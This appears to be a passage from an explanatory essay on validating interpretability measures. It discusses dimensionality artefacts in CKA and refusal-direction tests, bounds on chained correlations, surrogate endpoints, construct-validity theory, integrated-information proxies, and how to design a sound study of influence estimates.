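Some measures give high scores to unrelated activations simply because the activations have many dimensions. Researchers often compare two models by running both on the same n inputs and calculating centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly the models arrange the inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its value for independent activations grows with the models' width d, the number of activations in a layer. If the activations are independent Gaussian noise, the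 usual linear version comes out at about

d / (n + d)

With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.80 for a width of 4,000. Wider models can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common. Deeper models can too, because researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score.

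Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two models. They repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and count only similarity that exceeds what shuffling produces.

They applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. After the correction, most of the evidence from global measures such as CKA disappeared. Models still agreed significantly on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For neighbour measures, chance agreement is k/(n − 1), or about 1% with k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,000 inputs, and it doesn't depend on width. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions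 that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the contrast may not be only between local and global structure.

### When a low score can't show absence

Geometry can also give two measures the same negative result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from a single-author research programme on refusal and moral judgment in four open models. One arose in a test of whether the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B lies within a three-dimensional "moral subspace", spanned by directions that separate moral from other content.

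The measure was the projection fraction, the share of a direction's length that lies within the subspace. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out known moral directions one at a time and measured the projection fraction of each. They should have scored high, but at the last token before the model's reply they scored only 0.40 to 0.47. The random baseline was 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with the same pattern of variation. If known moral directions score no better than random ones, a low score for refusal can't show that refusal has no moral component.

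The cause was that activations at this token vary in very few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main axes of the activations. Ten equal variances give a PR of 10, and a single dominant one gives about 1. At this token the PR was 14.7. A random direction in 14.7 dimensions typically has a projection fraction of about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, on a three-dimensional subspace. In 4,096 equally important dimensions, the figure would be only 0.03, and a real moral direction would stand out easily.

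Reblitz-Richardson recommends measuring at another token or comparing the decision directions with each other. The directions for refusing a request and for judging it immoral had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.10, against a random baseline of 0.41. The note's interpretation of this as active separation seems too strong. If the random values are roughly normal, about a third of them would be 0.10 or lower, so the result shows only that the test detected no connection.

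In Qwen2.5-7B, the opposite problem appeared at other tokens, where one of thousands of dimensions carried 59% of the variance. Nearly all random directions lined up with it, which raised the baseline cosine similarity to 0.995. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance helped, but it can also remove real differences.

Reblitz-Richardson divided OLMo's refusal signal among its attention heads, MLPs and embeddings. The contributions should have added up to the actual signal, but their sum was 3.05 times as large. OLMo rescales each block's output before adding it to the running total of activations, and the attribution had skipped this step. Including it brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the MLPs' share from 0.23 to 0.38, so the error had distorted the relative importance of components as well as the total. The original check missed the error because it required a ratio of at least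 0.90 but set no upper limit. Two attribution methods that both skipped the rescaling could have agreed closely and still been wrong.

The evidence comes from one programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the models. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the note includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can't show how many the checks missed. The participation ratio can also give false alarms. In GPT-OSS-20B it was low at the decision token, but the positive control still beat the random baseline there, 0.53 to 0.48.

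### Choosing a control

| Control | False agreement it can expose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | Both measures respond to the input text or the architecture | Random networks preserve some real structure |
| Permuted labels or pairings | Both probes memorise, or high dimensions inflate similarity | The shuffle has to preserve the suspected shortcut, such as position |
| Uncovered features | A score rises even on features that the SAE doesn't track | Requires planted features, and correlated features can give real clues |
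| Positive controls | Two measures report absence because neither could detect the property | Requires a case in which the property is known to be present |
| Partialling out common trends | Both measures follow training time or model size | Misses trends that researchers measure badly, and can remove real change |

Researchers can also apply some of these controls to the agreement between measures. If two explanation scores correlate at 0.7 across the latents of a trained model and at 0.65 across those of a random one, most of the agreement probably doesn't depend on what the model learned. This reasoning works only for properties that come from training. For example, activation patching and a good approximation to it should agree even on a random network, because its components also have causal effects.

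## What may be concluded when toy and large-model results agree?

Controls can rule out some trivial reasons why two measures agree. Researchers often want to go further and link several agreements in a chain, but the chain can be much weaker evidence than each agreement in it. For example, if a proxy matches the exact value in a toy system and also matches a second proxy in a language model, the toy system seems to support the second proxy.

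### Chained correlations

Suppose A correlates with B at r, and B correlates with C at s. The correlation between A and C can then be as low as

rs − √[(1 − r²)(1 − s²)]

and as high as the same expression with a plus sign. Two correlations of 0.7 give 0.49 − 0.51, or −0.02, so A and C may be unrelated. Two correlations of 0.8 guarantee only 0.28, and two of 0.9 guarantee 0.62.

If we draw each measure as an arrow with one coordinate per case, measured from the mean, the correlation between two measures is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If A and B have a correlation of 0.7, their arrows are about 46 degrees apart. If C lies another 46 degrees beyond B, it is roughly at right angles to A, so A and C are almost uncorrelated even though each has a correlation of 0.7 with B.

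The correlation between A and C equals the product rs when the parts of A and C that B doesn't explain are uncorrelated. This is often a reasonable assumption. Heo and colleagues judged compressed influence estimates by their agreement with EK-FAC, and the errors from compression probably have little to do with EK-FAC's errors. But suppose the compressed estimates correlated with EK-FAC at 0.95, and EK-FAC correlated with retraining at only 0.22, the score it reached on Pythia-14M. The product would be 0.21, and without the assumption, the correlation between the compressed estimates and retraining could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.51.

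Psychologists considered this problem in the 1950s. Some proposed that evidence for an older test also supports a new one if the new test predicts the older test's scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, replied that this holds only if the two tests correlate so highly that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own.

The bound also requires all three correlations to describe the same population. If a proxy correlates with the exact value at 0.95 in toy networks, and with a second proxy at 0.95 in a language model, either proxy could still have a zero or negative correlation with the exact value in the language model.

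Matched cases help only partly. Suppose each SAE recipe has a recovery score and a proxy score on synthetic data, and a proxy score on a language model. The bound applies to these three scores, but researchers want to know how well each recipe recovers the language model's own features, and they have no score for that.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for an outcome such as survival. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled only patients whose irregular heartbeats had responded to drug treatment. Even so, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the two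 drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. Statisticians usually test it with four conditions:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

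The heart drugs did not meet the last condition, because they also affected survival in a way that didn't depend on how regular the heartbeat was. Two patients with equally regular heartbeats had different risks of death if only one was taking a drug.

SAE reconstruction can fail in the same way, with a change of design as the treatment and recovery of planted features as the outcome. Reconstruction predicted recovery almost perfectly among Korznikov and colleagues' eight SAEs. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best and recovered the features poorly. Because each new design is a new treatment, a score that worked for earlier designs may fail for it, especially if researchers developed the design to improve that score.

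Testing the last condition requires data on the true outcome, and a surrogate that passes for one drug may still fail for another. Medical statisticians check across many trials whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. SAE researchers can make the same comparison across many SAE designs and several kinds of synthetic data. But unlike doctors, who eventually learn which patients survived, they cannot observe whether an SAE has found a language model's true features.

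### Five claims, from weak to strong

When toy and large-model results agree, researchers may have any of five claims in mind, and each needs evidence that the one before it does not:

| Claim | Extra evidence needed | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator is accurate in the toy family | Exact values for every kind of case in the family | SGLD estimated the LLC well at generic solutions of linear networks but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones |
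| The proxy ranks cases correctly there | Cases as alike as the ones users will compare | Sparse probing with 16 latents put nearly all trained SAEs above 99% |
| The proxy ranks cases correctly in large models | Exact values for a random sample of large-model cases | SAE scores have no exact values there to sample |
| The proxy measures the named construct | Dissimilar methods, and cases in which the construct varies separately from its rivals | Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ ranked models much as reasoning benchmarks did |
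| The construct explains behaviour | Interventions on the construct that have the predicted effect on new inputs | Many of Drori's pruned circuits failed when both people in a sentence had the same gender |

The conclusions in this order don't strictly imply one another. An inaccurate estimator can rank every case correctly, and an estimator with a small average error can misrank cases that differ by less than that error. A proxy can also rank large models correctly without measuring the quantity it is named for.

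Agreement between a toy result and a large-model result is evidence mainly about the third claim, and only if the large-model result doesn't depend on the proxy in question. The match between synthetic data and SAEBench for Matryoshka SAEs does not meet this condition.

Evidence for the fourth claim depends on how the cases vary. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example where sentiment and topic always change together in the data. A method trained on such data can find the combination but can't separate the two. More such data wouldn't help, but even a modest number of cheerful and gloomy texts on the same topic might.

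Researchers can also state how valid a measure is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. At least 16% of the test's reliable variance is then irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range but more informative than calling the test valid.

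### Constructs as places in a theory

Researchers may agree on all the correlations but disagree on whether a score measures a construct, because they have different ideas of what measurement requires.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. Their best example is temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, and thermometers agreed with touch only roughly. But thermometer readings agreed closely with one another, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and kinetic theory later explained why mercury expands. The thermometer became more trustworthy than touch, which people had first used to check it. Because one theory covers both, physicists also speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in completely different ways.

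The best argument for using the local learning coefficient (LLC) in transformers comes from singular learning theory, which connects the LLC to the volume of low-loss weights, to Bayesian inference and to compression. These connections don't depend on a network being linear. Nobody has exact LLC values for transformers, but if estimates fit the pattern the theory predicts, the theory could justify extending conclusions from linear networks to transformers, much as physical theory justifies estimates of the sun's temperature.

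So far, the LLC estimates rise as models become harder to compress, as predicted, but they are far too small to match the predicted number of bits. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers some freedom in choosing which part of a theoretical network to change when a prediction fails, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the error here comes from the sampler. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, the LLC is a well-founded construct, but its estimates in billion-parameter transformers are not yet good measurements of it.

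Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, defends Cronbach and Meehl's approach for language-model abilities such as reasoning. The approach doesn't require showing that reasoning exists as a separate thing inside a model, and researchers can give the same model many more tests than they could give a person. Measures of a network's internals are similarly easy to test, but most have much less theory behind them than the LLC.

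### Constructs as causes of scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a simpler standard. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and validation should study how the attribute produces the score.

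This standard suits interpretability in one way, because researchers can change an attribute directly and see whether the score changes. For example, sparse probing could be used to measure whether an SAE's decoder directions are right. One-latent probing tracked the accuracy of those directions in the synthetic tests, but Chanin's shuffling experiment on Gemma showed that the directions have almost no direct effect on the score. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, sparse probing therefore isn't a valid measure of decoder directions, though it may usefully predict their accuracy in normally trained SAEs. It could still be a valid measure of something in the encoder.

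The account is harder to apply when researchers don't know whether the attribute exists. Synthetic data contains planted features by construction, but "the true features" of Gemma may not be a definite set of directions. If they aren't, no score could validly measure how many of them an SAE has found.

One reply is that interpretability could show the attributes exist by finding the mechanisms behind them. Freiesleben considers this reply for abilities such as reasoning and finds the evidence too fragmentary, because the known mechanisms are for narrow things such as addition or a particular landmark. The reply is also partly circular, because researchers would have to find the mechanisms with tools that themselves need validation.

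### Usefulness instead of truth

A pragmatist could say that none of this matters if a measure works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who recommend proxy tasks where success would bring researchers closer to a final goal. The pragmatist has a strong case against internal scores such as reconstruction error, which can improve without enabling anyone to do anything new.

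The best case for this view is Yu and colleagues' tests of TRAK, an influence method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023. Using the gradient of the log-odds instead of the gradient the theory requires makes the scores harder to defend as estimates of influence. But in these tests, removing the documents selected with the log-odds gradient and retraining reduced accuracy much more. So regardless of what the log-odds scores measure, somebody who wants to remove a fact from a model's training data has good reason to prefer them.

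Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the proxy task but failure on the final goal. They cite SAE-based probes that worked on familiar data and failed on new data. Scores based on log-odds might likewise work for facts but fail for habits that a model learns from thousands of documents. A pragmatist can answer by testing each new use separately, which is reasonable when the tests are practical and failures are easy to see. This approach is much less reassuring when the measure is meant to detect a problem that nobody can observe directly.

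### Stating what the evidence identifies

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to describe their claims in the language of causal inference. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. The evidence identifies an answer if every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out gives that answer.

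The computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level "ladder" of causation sorts claims into associations, interventions and counterfactuals, and evidence from one level doesn't establish claims at the next. For example, a probe that predicts refusal from a model's activations shows an association. Changing the activations and observing more refusals shows the effect of an intervention. A counterfactual claim would be that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had answered.

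In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

Hadad and colleagues' six-node XOR network shows what this approach adds to activation patching. Removing any one of the first five nodes breaks the full network, but none of them is necessary for producing the output, because 16 sets of nodes reproduce it and no node belongs to all 16. A researcher could truthfully report either the effects of removing each node from the full network or the whole set of working circuits, but the evidence doesn't identify a single mechanism.

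Joshi and colleagues seem too cautious about some counterfactuals when they describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Researchers can run a language model again on the same prompt, with the same random choices and a different activation, and see what happens, whereas nobody can repeat a moment in a person's life with one thing changed. Verification is still difficult when the claim is about a concept such as honesty, because researchers first have to know which activations to change and which to leave alone.

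### Integrated information as a precedent

Consciousness researchers have already tried to extend a measure from tiny systems to large ones. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, links consciousness to how much more information a system's state carries about its past and future than its parts carry separately. The theory has a formula for this quantity, called Φ (phi).

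Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, report that the computation needed for the 2014 version of Φ grows as n × 53ⁿ for n on-off elements. Each extra element multiplies the computation by more than 53, so the practical limit is about 10 to 12 elements. They computed exact values for 2,032 random networks of three to six elements and compared them with several substitutes for Φ.

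Shortcuts that simplified parts of the exact calculation correlated with it at more than 0.99, but saved too little work to reach much larger systems. Measures that could handle larger systems did less well. These are their rank correlations with each network's highest Φ:

| Measure | All networks | Without the two simplest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
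| Φ*, based on how well a decoder that ignores links between parts can recover past states | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity, based on how far the activity can be compressed | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The last column leaves out networks with a Φ of 0, which split into independent parts without loss, and networks with a Φ of 1, which are mostly simple rings. So part of the agreement came from telling these networks apart from the rest. Low scores were also more informative than high ones, because networks with high scores varied widely in Φ. Nilsen and colleagues treat a match in small systems as a necessary condition for using a measure to test the theory, and say it is uncertain whether their results extend to larger systems.

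Other researchers have used Lempel-Ziv complexity to distinguish conscious from unconscious states in brain recordings. This finding and the correlation of 0.72 don't together show that Φ tracks consciousness in the brain, because both could be right even if Φ had nothing to do with consciousness. The bound on chained correlations doesn't apply, since the correlation was measured in networks of up to six elements and the brain recordings came from people.

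Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six candidate measures with one another instead of with the exact value. As the random noise in a system's two connected nodes became more alike, one measure grew without limit, one didn't change, three fell to zero and one became negative.

The same measures agreed much better when used to rank six networks of eight nodes. In the two-node test, integrated synergy had fallen to zero while geometric integrated information hadn't changed, but here the two gave the same ranking. A simple control, the total information that the system's state carries about its next state, also gave that ranking. The agreement was therefore no evidence that either measure captured anything beyond the control, though a researcher who had seen only this ranking might have taken it as convergent validity.

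Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, argue that researchers shouldn't call these measures approximations of Φ in the brain. An approximation requires two well-defined quantities and a limit on how far apart they can be. Φ isn't well defined for the brain, because its formula assumes that the future depends only on the present state, and standard ways of modelling brain activity break that assumption. Nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system.

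The most successful proxy is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. It is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and doctors use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues find these results encouraging for the theory, but also compatible with weaker versions of it and arguably with rival theories. The index's clinical usefulness therefore doesn't show that Φ is the right account of consciousness.

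By the same strict standard, an SAE score isn't an approximation of feature recovery in a language model. Influence functions come closer to meeting the standard because retraining gives them a well-defined target, but nobody has a useful bound on their error in large networks.

### An adequate study

A study of influence estimates could support the stronger claims well, because retraining provides exact values at small scale and a few exact values at larger scale. The study could use 200 small groups of documents, all included in the training data of both a small and a large language model. Each group would get scores for two constructs, such as its influence on a factual answer and on a grammatical choice. Some groups should affect mainly the factual answer, some mainly the grammatical choice, some both and some neither, so that the constructs can vary separately.

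The study needs at least two dissimilar methods. EK-FAC could be one. Another could briefly train the finished model on each group and record the change in its answers, which doesn't require an estimate of the loss curvature. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that three independent methods are the minimum for measuring validity. If two methods correlate at 0.4, the construct may account for 40% of the variance in each, or for all of it in one and 16% in the other. With three methods whose errors are independent, the construct's share of the variance in the first is

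r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between methods 1 and 2, and so on. Correlations of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.5, or half the variance. In the small model, retraining can serve as the third method, with repeated runs to show how noisy it is.

Researchers should also obtain exact values in several toy families, such as logistic regression, small transformers trained on ordinary text, and small transformers trained on invented facts. A proxy that works in all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one. As negative controls, researchers could score documents that were never in the training data and documents that share words with the question but are irrelevant to it. They could also compute scores using a copy of the model with random weights. High scores in these controls would show that the method responds to something other than influence.

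In the large model, researchers could test only a few of the groups by retraining without them. They should choose most of these at random, because a sample of the highest-scoring groups would miss any important ones that the methods scored too low. They could add a few groups on which the methods disagree most, to find out which method is wrong, but should leave these out when estimating the overall correlation. They should also write down in advance what results would count against the proxy.

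The number of cases matters as much as the design. Chanin's main comparison used 35 trained SAEs. With that many cases, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.40 to 0.81, so the two measures could share between 16% and 65% of their variance. With 200 cases, the interval narrows to about 0.56 to 0.72.

Comparing two correlations takes even more data. Suppose a proxy's true correlation with the exact value is 0.65 in one toy family and 0.45 in another. Researchers would need about 190 cases in each family to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 35 in each, they would usually find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the proxy transfers.

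Sampling error also weakens chains. Two correlations of exactly 0.9 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.62 between the ends of the chain. If each 0.9 is estimated from 35 cases, either true correlation could be as low as 0.81. If both are that low, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.31.
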